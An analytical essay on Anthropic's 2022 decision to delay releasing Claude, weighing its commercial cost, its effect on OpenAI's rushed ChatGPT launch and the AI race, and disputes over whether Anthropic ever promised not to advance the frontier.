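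He believes Anthropic has made the race considerably faster. Its progress put pressure on OpenAI and Google, and Chinese developers improved their systems by training them on Claude's answers, a practice called distillation. In his view, Anthropic also has an incentive to think badly of its competitors, because the more it trusts them, the harder it becomes to justify its own speed. Employees who see themselves as altruists have a personal incentive too, because it is painful for them to think their work may be harmful.

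Zarkesh nonetheless gives Anthropic "a great deal of credit". He praises its safety research, its work with politicians on regulation, and the precedents it set for openness about risks. He also mentions recent sacrifices it made without waiting for rivals, including delaying the training of its next model. This praise makes his criticism more persuasive. But he arrived two years after the decision on Claude, so his belief in the founders' sincerity rests on having known some of them later.

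As a remedy, he proposes more trust between the companies. He was impressed that OpenAI had published its models' perplexity losses, which measure how well the models predict text and which laboratories normally guard closely. He called this an "olive branch", but admitted that OpenAI may expect to gain if regulators adopt the measure. According to the Chinese technology site IT Home, citing Business Insider, he also urged Amodei and Altman to talk more, and wrote that it is hard to lead by example after alienating the people one hopes to influence. This argument directly challenges the *race to the top*, Anthropic's name for its strategy of competing at the frontier while setting safety practices that rivals feel pressure to copy.

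The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, had published a harsher criticism a week earlier, on 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. In an open statement, *The MisAnthropic Statement*, the signatories write that Anthropic warns of the dangers of self-improving AI, "yet races to build it first". They accuse it of using "safety branding" to attract investors and employees while it "quietly weakened its safety pledges", and conclude that it "is not a safe AI company". More than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #86*, the Center's newsletter.

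The weakened pledges include the one that Zarkesh mentions. Constantin (2026), in *'Not a safe AI company'*, reports that the Center objected to a February 2026 change to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy that removed the unilateral commitments to pause. The published policy links a model's capability to required safeguards. The Center also said that Anthropic had lobbied to weaken AI safety bills and presented self-improving AI to investors as a core advantage. Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a think tank, told Perrigo in 2024 that such voluntary arrangements "could easily fall by the wayside to the profit motive".

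The signatories include Nobel laureates, safety researchers and Geoffrey Irving, who worked with Amodei at OpenAI in 2017. Some have commercial interests. Igor Babuschkin co-founded xAI, which competes with Anthropic, and Thomas Wolf co-founded Hugging Face, which distributes openly available models. Another signatory, Guillaume Verdon, founded a movement that wants AI built as fast as possible, and would presumably have welcomed Claude's release in 2022. The list shows that distrust of Anthropic is widespread, but the signatories would be unlikely to agree on what the company should have done instead.

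The statement does not mention 2022 or whether the founders were ever sincere. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center, spoke of "a company that convinces itself its own dominance is the greater good". This is close to Zarkesh's diagnosis, since people who convince themselves of something are not lying about it. The complaint about safety branding is closer to the sceptics' view. Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, describes Anthropic as losing allies who helped to build it.

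Anthropic's later speed does not prove that its values changed. A company whose rule was to wait only while its rivals waited would have held Claude back in the summer of 2022 and competed hard after ChatGPT. The pause commitment is better evidence of change because it was meant to bind Anthropic whatever its rivals did.

### Where the readings part

One disagreement is about how much Anthropic gave up. If it gave up a large and foreseeable gain, as Amodei maintains, the decision is hard to explain without a real concern about safety. But it gave up much less at the time if it could not have served many customers or did not expect to find them, however large the loss looks now.

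Anthropic's decision could have been sincere even if the delay slowed no one down, because a person can make a genuine sacrifice that achieves nothing. But the delay's effect on other companies matters a great deal in judging whether the decision was right and whether others should copy it. People at OpenAI reportedly already knew about Claude, which could have led them to speed up even though the public had never seen it.

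People also disagree about whether the decision was part of a lasting policy. Some of Anthropic's supporters thought the company had committed to never pushing the frontier forward, and felt misled when it released Claude 3 in March 2024. Others see the decision as a judgement about one product in the summer of 2022 that didn't commit Anthropic to anything later.

The last question is whether Anthropic would hold back a model again. Mowshowitz concluded from the October 2026 share prospectus that the company will not act alone in *pacing the frontier*, Amodei's phrase for slowing capability progress so that safety work can keep up. It will admit outside evaluators on its own, but wants the other measures to apply to the whole industry. He also found that Anthropic's business plan depends on recursive self-improvement, and that the company expects to lose to rivals without it. Yet Anthropic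 accepted some delays in 2026. Constantin reports in *I take responsibility* (2026) that it held Mythos back for four months, and in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (2026) that it postponed its next model by six weeks.

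## What holding back cost Anthropic

Amodei called the decision "very commercially expensive" on Kamath's podcast, NDTV reported. Two years earlier, Perrigo had written that it "likely cost Anthropic billions of dollars". Both were judging the loss after ChatGPT had made OpenAI famous. The loss Anthropic could have expected in the summer of 2022 may have been much smaller, and it is a better measure of how much Amodei knowingly gave up.

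### The loss in hindsight

Perrigo does not explain his estimate of billions of dollars, but he probably meant the company's value rather than lost sales. OpenAI's own revenue was reportedly running at about $2 billion a year at the end of 2023, so Anthropic could hardly have missed several billion dollars of sales by the time he wrote. But investors pay for the sales they expect in future, and a hit product can add billions to a company's value within weeks.

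According to NDTV, Amodei said of the decision to hold Claude back, "We probably ceded the lead on consumer AI because of that." Anthropic had no consumers in 2022, so he must have meant a lead that Claude would have gained by being released first.

ChatGPT's growth suggests what that lead might have been worth. It passed a million users in five days, and the investment bank UBS estimated that it had 100 million monthly users by January 2023. It had 100 million weekly users within a year of its launch, a billion by August 2026 and 1.2 billion by late September, according to The News in Data's *ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years*.

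Anthropic does not publish user numbers, so any comparison depends on outside estimates. The analytics firm Sensor Tower, cited by The News in Data, estimated that ChatGPT had about 1.1 billion monthly users in May 2026, four and a half times Claude's roughly 245 million.

Claude's share of worldwide visits to chatbot websites rose from under 2 per cent to 11.7 per cent in the year to October 2026, according to International Business Times' *ChatGPT vs Gemini vs Grok vs Claude* (2026). In the United States it reached 14.8 per cent, close to Google Gemini's 16.5 per cent. Most of this growth did not come from advertising, as paid traffic made up only 0.46 per cent of visits, according to Rijo's *Claude gains 540% in visits with 0.46% from paid traffic, Similarweb finds* (2026).

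ChatGPT's early start did not keep other companies out either. By their owners' counts, Meta AI took 20 months to reach a billion monthly users and Gemini took about 41, while ChatGPT took about 44 months to reach a billion weekly users, a harder target. Meta and Google could put their assistants into apps that billions of people already used. In June 2026, *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time* (Hale, 2026) described consumers as increasingly choosing Gemini. If Claude had taken the lead in 2022, Anthropic would have faced the same competition with no popular apps of its own. However, launching first is one of the few ways a company without such apps can win a mass audience.

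The 2022 decision caused only part of the delay. Anthropic opened its chat website to the public on 11 July 2023, more than seven months after ChatGPT came out. Its main reason for waiting had been fear of starting a race, but that cannot explain those months because, by Amodei's own account, the race had already begun. Perrigo reports that the decision came about three months before ChatGPT. If so, Anthropic stayed out of the consumer market more than twice as long after ChatGPT's release as before it. In early 2023, Anthropic could probably still have gained some of the lead that Amodei says it gave up in 2022.

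### What people expected in 2022

OpenAI launched ChatGPT as a free "research preview", and its own staff did not foresee the demand. Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel reported in *The Atlantic* in November 2023 that some employees had bet on how many people would use it in the first week. The highest guess was 100,000, but about a million people signed up in five days. OpenAI had been selling access to language models for two years, so these employees had more experience of the market than anyone at Anthropic.

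OpenAI's forecasts were fairly modest even after ChatGPT's launch. In December 2022, Reuters reported that the company had told investors to expect revenue of $200 million in 2023 and $1 billion in 2024.

By Perrigo's account, Amodei was more optimistic about Claude than OpenAI's staff were about ChatGPT. But in a later interview with Fortune, he said of Anthropic's founding, "We didn't have any idea about how we would make money" (Kahn, 2025, *Anthropic is all in on 'AI safety'*). The founding was more than a year before the decision on Claude, and he may have changed his mind by then. Still, his sister was speaking of products only as a later possibility in the spring of 2022, so any change must have come shortly before the decision.

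Amodei's fear of a race suggests that he expected Claude to attract attention, since rivals would not have hurried to copy a chatbot nobody noticed. But impressing other AI companies is easier than winning paying customers. Amodei also thought a race might end in catastrophe, so he could reasonably have held back even if he considered a race unlikely. He could have sincerely feared a race while thinking a launch would most likely earn very little.

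### Whether Anthropic could have served the public

A chatbot costs its owner money every time someone uses it, because each answer takes computing power. Altman said in December 2022 that a ChatGPT conversation cost OpenAI a few cents on average, and he called the total "eye-watering".

Suppose each conversation with Claude had cost Anthropic 3 cents, and each user had ten a month. A million users would have cost $300,000 a month, which Anthropic could easily have paid. A hundred million would have cost $30 million a month, or $360 million a year, about half of the $704 million Anthropic had raised in its first two funding rounds. The company needed that money for research and training new models.

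Anthropic would also have needed enough chips to run the model, and it has not published how many it had in 2022. Tom Brown's reported remark about underdeveloped infrastructure suggests the company was not ready for a large audience. OpenAI had a big advantage here because Microsoft had invested $1 billion in it in 2019 and ran OpenAI's models in its data centres.

Anthropic was also short of staff. Kahn reports that it had fewer than 200 employees even in late 2023. Running a public chatbot takes people to keep the service working, deal with complaints and catch users who abuse it. Anthropic would have had to take them from research or hire them quickly.

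These shortages would have slowed Claude's growth but would not necessarily have prevented its success. OpenAI often had to turn users away in ChatGPT's first months because its servers were full, but ChatGPT kept growing. Its popularity also brought in money. In January 2023, Microsoft announced a further investment in OpenAI, reportedly of $10 billion. A popular Claude would probably have attracted a large backer too, although Anthropic could not have been sure of finding one in time.

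### The expected sacrifice

A worked example shows how far apart the expected loss and the later loss could be. The numbers are invented. Suppose that a launch in the summer of 2022 could have turned out in one of three ways, each compared with launching several months later:

- **A flop** costs Anthropic $50 million in computing and staff time.
- **A modest success** adds $300 million to the company's value.
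- **A hit** on the scale of ChatGPT adds $10 billion.

The expected gain from launching is the sum of each possible result's value multiplied by its probability. Anthropic expects to give up this amount by waiting.

| Chance of a hit | Chance of a modest success | Chance of a flop | Expected gain from launching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 25% | 74% | $138 million |
| 5% | 25% | 70% | $540 million |
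| 30% | 25% | 45% | about $3.05 billion |

Someone who thought Claude had a 5 per cent chance of being a hit would have expected waiting to cost Anthropic $540 million. If Claude would have been a hit, waiting actually cost $10 billion, more than 18 times as much.

Claude might not have done as well as ChatGPT. Meta's free BlenderBot 3 had not become a hit, and OpenAI had the technology to respond quickly to a Claude release. If a server shortage and a fast response from OpenAI had cut the value of a hit from $10 billion to $4 billion, the expected loss at a 5 per cent chance of a hit would fall to $240 million.

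These are still large sums for a company of 50 people. On the middle estimate, Anthropic would have given up more than three quarters of the money it had raised in its first two rounds. The decision could therefore have been a real sacrifice even if nobody foresaw what ChatGPT would do. Whether it was depends mostly on how likely Amodei thought a hit was, and he has never given a figure. If he thought the chance was 30 per cent, he knowingly accepted an expected loss of about $3 billion, which fits Perrigo's account. If he thought it was 1 per cent, the expected loss was small enough for ordinary worries about staff and servers to outweigh it.

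### The business Anthropic built instead

Anthropic found most of its early customers through other companies. Singh points out that people who used Notion for work did not have to choose a chatbot, because Claude was already built into it. Anthropic later did especially well with programmers, and in February 2025 it introduced Claude Code, a tool that writes software.

By the summer of 2025, Anthropic had overtaken OpenAI in API revenue. Kahn reports that figures both companies gave to investors showed Anthropic earning $3.1 billion from its API and OpenAI earning $2.9 billion. OpenAI still had far more consumers, with about 800 million people using ChatGPT each week.

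Anthropic's total revenue grew twelvefold to nearly $4.6 billion in 2025 and then reached $11.5 billion in a single quarter, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts a $518 Billion Price Tag on AI Ambition* (2026). Mowshowitz puts revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion. In August 2025, the company had told investors it might bring in as much as $26 billion in all of 2026, and these two quarters alone exceeded that.

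On 18 November 2026 Anthropic priced its initial public offering at $83 a share, which valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. OpenAI's most recent valuation was $852 billion when Fortune (2026) compared the two companies in June. On these figures, Anthropic had become more valuable than OpenAI, even though it had let OpenAI release a chatbot first.

Waiting may still have cost Anthropic money. Measuring that cost would require comparing Anthropic with what it would have become if it had launched Claude in 2022, not with OpenAI. If it had launched first, Anthropic might have built the same business with companies and also won a large consumer audience. If that version of Anthropic would now be worth $1.8 trillion, the delay cost $300 billion, however well things went afterwards.

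The delay may also have helped Anthropic. A popular chatbot might have led it to chase a mass audience and neglect the business customers who later made it rich. Amodei told Kahn that consumer companies tend to end up selling their users' attention to advertisers, which gives them a reason to make products addictive. He thought selling to businesses fitted better with Anthropic's concern for safety. Businesses also pay for reliability, and some chose Claude because they considered it more secure.

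But Anthropic may have planned to sell to businesses anyway. If Vendrov's memory of November 2022 is right, that plan did not come from losing the consumer market to ChatGPT, so its success is weak evidence of whether the delay was worthwhile.

Anthropic's success may even have increased one part of the cost. When a young company sells shares to raise money, it has to sell a larger stake if investors value it less. Suppose Anthropic needed $1 billion in early 2023. If investors valued it at $5 billion including the new money, it would have to sell 20 per cent. If a hit chatbot had raised that value to $20 billion, 5 per cent would have been enough. The extra 15 percentage points would be worth $225 billion at the 2026 share price, before allowing for later share sales. Anthropic gets the same $1 billion in both cases, so this cost falls on the founders, employees and early investors who owned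 the company at the time.

Waiting was also riskier than it looks now. When ChatGPT appeared, Anthropic had no established product, and FTX, the exchange that had supplied most of its money, had just gone bankrupt. Amazon eventually committed $8 billion and Google invested $3 billion, but Amodei could not have counted on either investment in the summer of 2022.

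## Whether it slowed the race

Amodei claims that holding Claude back delayed the race between AI companies, though not that it prevented one. "Probably the world gained a few months," he said on Kamath's podcast in February 2026, as NDTV reported. However, reporting on OpenAI suggests that the company rushed ChatGPT out after hearing rumours of Anthropic's unreleased chatbot.

Amodei had a reason to present the decision in a good light. In The Singju Post's *People by WTF w/ Dario Amodei* (2026), a podcast transcript, he brings it up after Kamath tells him that people distrust anyone who claims to be doing good. It is his first example when he asks to be judged by Anthropic's actions. But his claim was fairly modest. He called the situation a "one-time overhang", a gap that a single launch would close. Anthropic could delay that launch, but once somebody had shown the public a good chatbot,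 holding back another would gain nothing.

### The most time it could have gained

An AI race is competition in which each developer moves faster, or tests less, because it expects others to. Amodei's argument assumes that such a race begins with the first launch that many people notice. Some evidence supports this. OpenAI had demonstrated a chatbot at a Microsoft conference earlier in 2022 and attracted almost no interest, according to The Verge's *Inside the launch — and future — of ChatGPT* (2024). Fortune compared ChatGPT to the iPhone, which changed the market even though it wasn't the first smartphone.

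Companies reacted quickly to ChatGPT. *How ChatGPT kicked off an AI arms race*, a February 2023 column by Kevin Roose of The New York Times reprinted in Khaleej Times, describes the first two months after ChatGPT's release. Google declared a "code red" and sped up work on many of its own AI products. Microsoft agreed to a $10 billion deal with OpenAI, and the Chinese company Baidu was preparing to release a chatbot in March.

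If releasing Claude would have had the same effect as releasing ChatGPT, then Anthropic delayed the race by the time between the date Claude could have come out and ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022.

| Possible launch of Claude | Reason for choosing the date | Time until ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| 30 April 2022 | Anthropic says it trained the first version that spring | 214 days, or seven months |
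| 31 August 2022 | Perrigo puts the decision some three months before ChatGPT | 91 days, or three months |
| 14 September 2022 | Amodei has said the delay lasted roughly six months, and Claude came out on 14 March 2023 | 77 days, or two and a half months |

The six-month figure comes from the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, an interview from early 2025. It is how long Anthropic delayed its own product. More than half of that time came after ChatGPT's launch, when Anthropic could no longer postpone the race. "A few months" therefore fairly describes the two later dates. Seven months would be an overestimate, since a model that worked in April was not necessarily ready for the public.

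Claude could have had a lead of at most three months over ChatGPT. Preparing a launch would have shortened that lead, and Anthropic had less computing power than OpenAI. If Anthropic had decided at the end of August to release Claude and had taken six weeks to prepare, Claude would have come out only seven weeks before ChatGPT.

Claude might also have gone unnoticed, in which case the race would have started with ChatGPT anyway and holding Claude back gained nothing. If a launch at the end of August had a 30 per cent chance of starting a race, the expected gain from holding Claude back would be 30 per cent of 91 days, or about 27 days. At 5 per cent, it would be less than five days. If Claude would probably have flopped, Anthropic gave up little by waiting, but the world also gained little. The chance of success with the public and the chance of starting a race are not quite the same, however,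 because a chatbot that impressed only other AI companies could still have made them hurry.

### Why OpenAI launched when it did

Roose's column was one of the earliest accounts of OpenAI's decision. In mid-November 2022, an executive told staff to release a chatbot in two weeks. Some were confused, because the company had spent the year preparing GPT-4 and planned to release it in early 2023 along with a few chatbots. Roose attributes this plan to three people with knowledge of the company, who also told him that some executives feared "rival companies" would upstage OpenAI by releasing chatbots before GPT-4. He does not name the rivals, and mentions Anthropic only as a company trying to raise money. The second motive he gives was to collect feedback that would help improve GPT-4.

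Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel did name Anthropic in their article for The Atlantic nine months later. They wrote that word had spread inside OpenAI that Anthropic was developing a chatbot, and that OpenAI's leaders then told employees to launch one within weeks. The article drew on interviews with ten current and former OpenAI employees, according to *The Saga at OpenAI* (Hendrix, 2023). According to a passage reproduced by Willison (2023), many employees who weren't directly involved, including some in safety roles, did not realise the launch had happened.

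The journalist Parmy Olson gives much the same account in *Hello, ChatGPT*, a chapter of her 2024 book *Supremacy*. She writes that rumours of Anthropic's chatbot stirred OpenAI's competitive instincts, but does not say who heard them or how. She also dates the managers' announcement to staff to early November, about a week earlier than Roose's column does.

The most detailed version is a June 2026 Reuters story, carried in Daily Sabah's *Anthropic vs. OpenAI* (2026). Four people familiar with the matter told Reuters that Altman ordered staff to speed up a chatbot after OpenAI learned of Anthropic's. OpenAI officials had at one point considered launching a chat assistant in March 2023, alongside GPT-4. Rumours of Anthropic's chatbot arrived in mid-November, and one of the four recalled that staff suddenly had "to ship this in two weeks".

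OpenAI employees who spoke under their own names gave other reasons. Two researchers, Liam Fedus and Christina Kim, told The Verge that OpenAI co-founder John Schulman had the deciding vote. He and Altman wanted to make AI available to people quickly. Some colleagues preferred to wait for GPT-4 or a more polished product. Olson reports that Altman also wanted people to get used to AI before the stronger model arrived.

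IT World Canada reported that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described ChatGPT's public release to Fortune as a last-ditch effort, partly because test users had not known what to ask. A February 2023 Forbes article, quoted by Willison (2025), says OpenAI had shelved the chatbot in autumn 2022 to work on more specialised tools. It changed its mind in November because those tools had failed to catch on inside the company and because image generators such as Stable Diffusion had caused a surge of interest in AI. The quoted passage does not mention Anthropic.

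These reasons can all be true. Altman had for years believed in releasing products early, which explains why OpenAI was willing to launch a chatbot, but not why it suddenly had two weeks to do it. News of a competitor explains the deadline better. The failure of the specialised tools might also explain a change of plan in November, but it gives no obvious reason to finish before the end of the month.

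The evidence for the rumour is fairly good. Roose reported the fear of rivals within about ten weeks of the launch, before Claude was for sale and before Anthropic had explained why it held back. Later reporters identified the rival as Anthropic. But their sources are anonymous, some may have spoken to more than one reporter, and they may have been guessing at Altman's motives. The named employees had a reason to leave Anthropic out, since people generally prefer to say that they launched a product because they believed in it.

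The hurry left OpenAI less time to test ChatGPT. Kim told The Verge that most of the system existed by mid-November but that nobody had yet tested it for security weaknesses, so the team spent much of the two weeks trying to break it. Some employees were uncomfortable about releasing it so quickly, according to *Hello, ChatGPT*, although Altman argued that hundreds of staff had already tried it. Amodei said he wanted to avoid this kind of haste, but if the reporting is right, Anthropic helped to cause it even though it had released nothing.

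### When a rival knows about a secret model

People who follow AI safety had suspected something like this before most of the reporting came out. In one online discussion, a commenter said that word of Claude's abilities had leaked to OpenAI employees, so it was unclear whether holding Claude back had done much to prevent racing. The commenter's best guess was that OpenAI had developed ChatGPT in large part because someone there saw or heard about a demonstration of Claude and was impressed. They gave this only about a 30 per cent chance because there were many other possible explanations.

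Later reporting supports part of that guess. OpenAI seems to have released ChatGPT when it did because of Anthropic, but it did not need Anthropic for the idea. The Verge traces ChatGPT to WebGPT, an OpenAI project from December 2021 that searched the internet and wrote answers. Reuters found that some OpenAI employees were already building a "super-assistant" in 2022, while Schulman worked separately on a chat interface. The reports also mention rumours, not a demonstration that anyone at OpenAI attended.

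Another participant replied that Anthropic could have put pressure on OpenAI and still have shown restraint. They ranked a company's options from least to most by how much each speeds up AI development: building nothing, building a model in complete secrecy, building one that competitors find out about, showing it off in public, and releasing it to customers. Anthropic intended to build its model in secret, but competitors seem to have found out about it. The participant added that ChatGPT's release and the excitement that followed were OpenAI's doing. Someone else objected that an action can be very bad even if worse ones were available.

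The same discussion raised the question of how much has to leak before a rival can catch up. Often the news that something works is most of what a competitor needs. OpenAI needed even less in November 2022, because it already had the model and the training method, and Anthropic had published its own method in April. OpenAI learned from the rumour that it might soon lose the chance to be first.

The table estimates the leak's effect from the reported dates. The estimate assumes that a Claude launch in August would have started a race, and that without the rumours OpenAI would have kept to a launch in mid-March 2023.

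| What Anthropic does | Start of the race |
|---|---|
| Releases Claude at the end of August | 31 August 2022 |
| Holds Claude back, but OpenAI hears of it | 30 November 2022 |
| Holds Claude back, and OpenAI hears nothing | Mid-March 2023 |
| Never builds a chatbot | Mid-March 2023 |

Holding Claude back delayed the race by three months compared with releasing it in August. Amodei was comparing these two choices, so his claim holds despite the leak. But on these dates, Anthropic sped up the race overall, starting it about three and a half months earlier than if it had never built Claude.

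OpenAI might have missed the March date, or another company might have launched first. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, has said that Google very nearly beat OpenAI with LaMDA, according to ITPro's *LaMDA was ChatGPT before ChatGPT*. But Google had kept LaMDA from general use since 2021, and many of its staff were sceptical or worried about safety, so it was probably not about to launch it that winter. A first launch in March would also have shown the public GPT-4, a much stronger model than the one behind ChatGPT, and the reaction might have been even more intense.

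Holding Claude back could even have sped up the race. While Claude stayed secret, OpenAI could still win the attention that goes to the first good chatbot, and it had reason to hurry because it did not know how long that chance would last. If Anthropic had sold a modest version to a few businesses in September, OpenAI could have tried it, concluded that it was no threat, and kept to its plan for March. In that case, holding Claude back would have started the race more than three months early.

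This would have required a quiet reception for Claude, and OpenAI's behaviour in November makes it less likely that the company would have responded calmly. OpenAI rushed out a chatbot because of a rumour, and would probably have rushed at least as fast in response to a real product that people were talking about. The leak shows that secrecy failed, but it also suggests Amodei was right to expect rivals to react.

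### What a few months were worth

A delay is useful only if someone makes use of the extra months. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic delayed Claude partly because "we weren't sure of the safety properties" of such a new technology. In the same answer he gave two examples of the company's safety research, constitutional AI and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model). He said interpretability had no commercial value for about its first four years. He did not say that either example depended on the delay.

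Constitutional AI is the research most likely to have benefited from the delay, because Anthropic must have done much of the work on it during those months, and a launch could have drawn researchers away. Anthropic had about 50 employees that summer, so three months of the whole company's time came to 150 person-months. If a launch would have occupied half the staff, holding back saved 75 person-months for research, or about six years of one person's work. That is useful to a small company, but it is not much compared with the work of the whole AI industry.

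Everyone outside Anthropic was less able to benefit from the delay. Governments could not use the time to prepare for a race they did not know was coming. Schools also had no warning, and had to deal with chatbot-written homework almost immediately. A public explanation from Anthropic in August might have let them prepare, but it would also have advertised the technology to competitors.

The later start did not necessarily make the race slower afterwards, because developers kept working during the delay. If they had stopped, every later advance would have arrived three months later too. OpenAI spent those months testing and adjusting GPT-4, so the race began in November from a more advanced position than it would have in August.

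In a simple model, a late start delays the race without changing its speed. If the race starts *d* months late and makes progress *r* times as fast as before, each later advance arrives *d* × (1 − 1/*r*) months late. If the race doubled the speed of progress, a three-month delay would put off later advances by a month and a half. If the race made progress only 25 per cent faster, the same delay would put them off by about 18 days.

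A later start could still produce a slower race if something changed how companies behaved in the meantime, such as a new law or an agreement to test models before release. No such change is known to have resulted from the delay in the autumn of 2022. The delay was too short to pass a law, and companies could hardly negotiate over a model that Anthropic was keeping quiet about.

Even a small postponement might be more valuable than it looks, because it could delay later capabilities too. Suppose 1,000 people are working on AI safety when a dangerous capability is about to arrive, and it arrives a month and a half later than it otherwise would. Together they gain 125 years of work, about twenty times what Anthropic's own researchers may have gained in 2022. This is probably the best argument for a short early delay, but it assumes that the number of safety researchers would have grown at the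 same pace despite the delay. If many of them joined the field because ChatGPT alarmed them, a later launch would have made them start later too, and much of the gain would disappear.

### What Claude's own release added

Anthropic released Claude on 14 March 2023, too late to have started the race. Roose had reported the month before that ChatGPT had more than 30 million users. GPT-4 came out on the same day as Claude and was the more important chatbot news.

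The release may still have had an effect. A race can speed up when another strong competitor joins, and OpenAI and Anthropic have watched each other closely since then. Anastasios Angelopoulos, who runs the AI testing company Arena, told Reuters that whenever Anthropic releases something, people bet that OpenAI will soon follow, "and vice versa".

A small increase in the field's speed would be enough to cancel the delay. Suppose that holding Claude back put off later advances by a month and a half, the more favourable of the two estimates above. Almost 45 months passed between Claude's release and early December 2026. If competition from Anthropic made the whole field progress just over 3 per cent faster during that time, AI would now be as advanced as if Anthropic had neither held Claude back nor sped up the field.

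## From staying behind the frontier to leading it

Within four years of holding back its first chatbot, Anthropic had a fair claim to be the leading AI company. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* describes a near-consensus among insiders, in late 2025 and early 2026, that Anthropic had pulled ahead of OpenAI in the areas that mattered. Some people who spoke with Dario Amodei in Anthropic's early years say he described a standing policy of not pushing the frontier forward. If they are right, the 2022 decision applied that policy, and Anthropic has since abandoned it. If the decision concerned only one product, Anthropic's later lead does not contradict it.

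### What Anthropic wrote and what it told investors

The closest Anthropic came to publishing such a rule was a sentence in its March 2023 essay on AI safety. Anthropic said it generally did not publish its capabilities research (work that makes models better at tasks in general) because "we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress". The sentence expresses a wish and is about publishing, so it does not limit how strong a model Anthropic may build or sell. But the same reasoning applies to product launches, which can speed up competitors as much as research papers can. Two sentences later, Anthropic explained why it had held Claude back.

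In the same essay, Anthropic described a "difficult trade-off". It wanted to avoid speeding up the deployment of dangerous technology in the name of safety research, but it also feared that excessive caution would leave the most safety-conscious researchers working on systems far behind the frontier. Anthropic called its approach "a balancing act", which left the company free to weigh these risks differently later.

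Anthropic presented a more ambitious plan to investors. In 2023, TechCrunch reported on a leaked pitch deck in which Anthropic planned a far more capable model. *Anthropic release Claude 3, claims greater than GPT-4*, an online discussion from March 2024, quotes the deck's claim that the companies training the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles".

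The essay is about publishing research and the deck is about training models, so they do not strictly contradict each other. But the deck's prediction makes the potential loss from waiting look much larger. In 2022, Anthropic risked losing a market by holding back. If the leaders of 2025 and 2026 were going to be impossible to catch, a company that fell behind in those years would permanently lose its place at the frontier.

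In August 2023, seven months before Claude 3 came out, Amodei said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that Anthropic's strategy had changed. He said the company had been "relatively responsible" because it had not caused the acceleration of the previous winter. Once that had happened, he said, "we did a lot of things to stay on the frontier", though staying on the frontier is different from moving it forward. He added that weighing costs and benefits leads to different strategies at different times, which fits his later description of 2022 as a one-time overhang.

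### Claude 3

Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024 in three sizes, the largest called Opus. It described Opus as "leading the frontier of general intelligence" and said the model beat its peers on most of the common benchmarks (standard sets of test questions). Willison, in *The new Claude 3 model family from Anthropic*, called this "a really big deal" because no other model had consistently beaten GPT-4 since its release about a year earlier. He noted that the scores were Anthropic's own.

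Anthropic's comparison made Claude look better than it was, because it mostly used scores from the original GPT-4 of March 2023, although OpenAI had since released improved versions called GPT-4 Turbo. The person who started the March 2024 discussion compiled the published scores and found that a Turbo version from November 2023 beat Opus on every benchmark for which both had results. Anthropic acknowledged in a footnote that engineers had reported higher scores for a newer GPT-4 model. Opus did exceptionally well, though, on a set of graduate-level science questions for which the newer GPT-4 models had no published scores.

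Another participant tested the models on 267 word puzzles from The New York Times. GPT-4 Turbo scored 31.0, Opus 27.3 and the next model 17.7. But benchmarks can miss what users notice. One participant first wrote that Claude 3 did not substantially advance the frontier. After using it for a day, they decided that it did so "at least a little", because it was noticeably better at programming and mathematical reasoning.

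Claude 3 was therefore about level with the best public model, and better for some purposes. The announcement departed more clearly from Anthropic's past than the model did. In March 2022, Amodei had said on the Future of Life Institute's podcast that Anthropic should not try to "ramp up excitement or hype" about the latest advances. Two years later, the company was advertising an advance of its own. It also explained its strategy in a new way, writing that it was pushing "the boundaries of AI capabilities" on the hypothesis that being at the frontier was the best way to steer AI towards good outcomes.

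### The disputed promise

The release prompted several people to describe what they had understood Anthropic's policy to be. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic, said Amodei had given him the impression that the company was committed to not meaningfully advancing the frontier. His account is first-hand, but the post containing it later disappeared, and it survives because other people quoted it.

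The pseudonymous writer Gwern gave a fuller first-hand account in *Anthropic release Claude 3, claims greater than GPT-4*, describing a long conversation with Amodei in late October 2022. Gwern understood that Anthropic would invest heavily in scaling and build models at or beyond the frontier for safety research, but would sell access only to "second-best models". It would catch up only after someone else had raised the standard, so that it could stay relevant without contributing to races.

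Gwern wrote this down 17 months after the conversation, so the details may be unreliable. But the policy Gwern describes matches what Anthropic was doing at the time of the conversation, a month before ChatGPT's release, when it was still holding Claude back. Gwern pointed out that the policy also matches the next two releases. Claude came out after ChatGPT, and Claude 2 was substantially weaker than GPT-4, although it could read much longer documents.

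Some of the evidence on this side is second-hand. A critic of Anthropic reports that Nishad Singh, a former FTX executive and another early investor, came away with the same impression as Moskovitz. The same critic says Anthropic's leaders gave similar assurances to prospective employees and donors, but does not name them.

Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher who joined Anthropic in 2023, remembers the company's strategy differently. When he was trying to understand it before he joined, he never got the impression that Anthropic would refuse to advance the state of the art. He thought the strategy was "more amorphous" than that, and that Anthropic would think carefully about when to release models and would advance capabilities for the sake of safety research. He is giving a first-hand account of what he heard, but he was not present at the conversations with Moskovitz or Gwern.

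In a later exchange, a critic told Hubinger that another Anthropic employee had confidently said the promise was widespread in 2022. When the critic privately sent him the employee's words, Hubinger replied that they were not new to him and that they referred to general thoughts about strategy, which had always been clearly distinct from commitments. Outsiders cannot judge who was right, because the words are still private. Another observer raised Moskovitz's account with several employees at a social gathering. Some said that what Moskovitz described had never been an explicit commitment, but might have reflected the company's priorities a couple of years earlier.

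Amodei most likely described a strategy he was really following, and his listeners expected it to last, which would reconcile these accounts. Two people who talked to him understood much the same policy, so he probably did describe something like it. But neither has produced a written promise, and even critics in the discussion admitted that they knew of no public statement in which Anthropic ruled out pushing the frontier.

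That would not entirely clear Anthropic. One critic argued that the company must have known what people believed and never corrected them. In the critic's view, the belief helped Anthropic recruit engineers who did not want to work for a company racing to build powerful AI, without binding it to a promise. A defender replied that Amodei's public remarks were compatible with releasing a model comparable to GPT-4 a year later, and that the community's belief had been wishful thinking.

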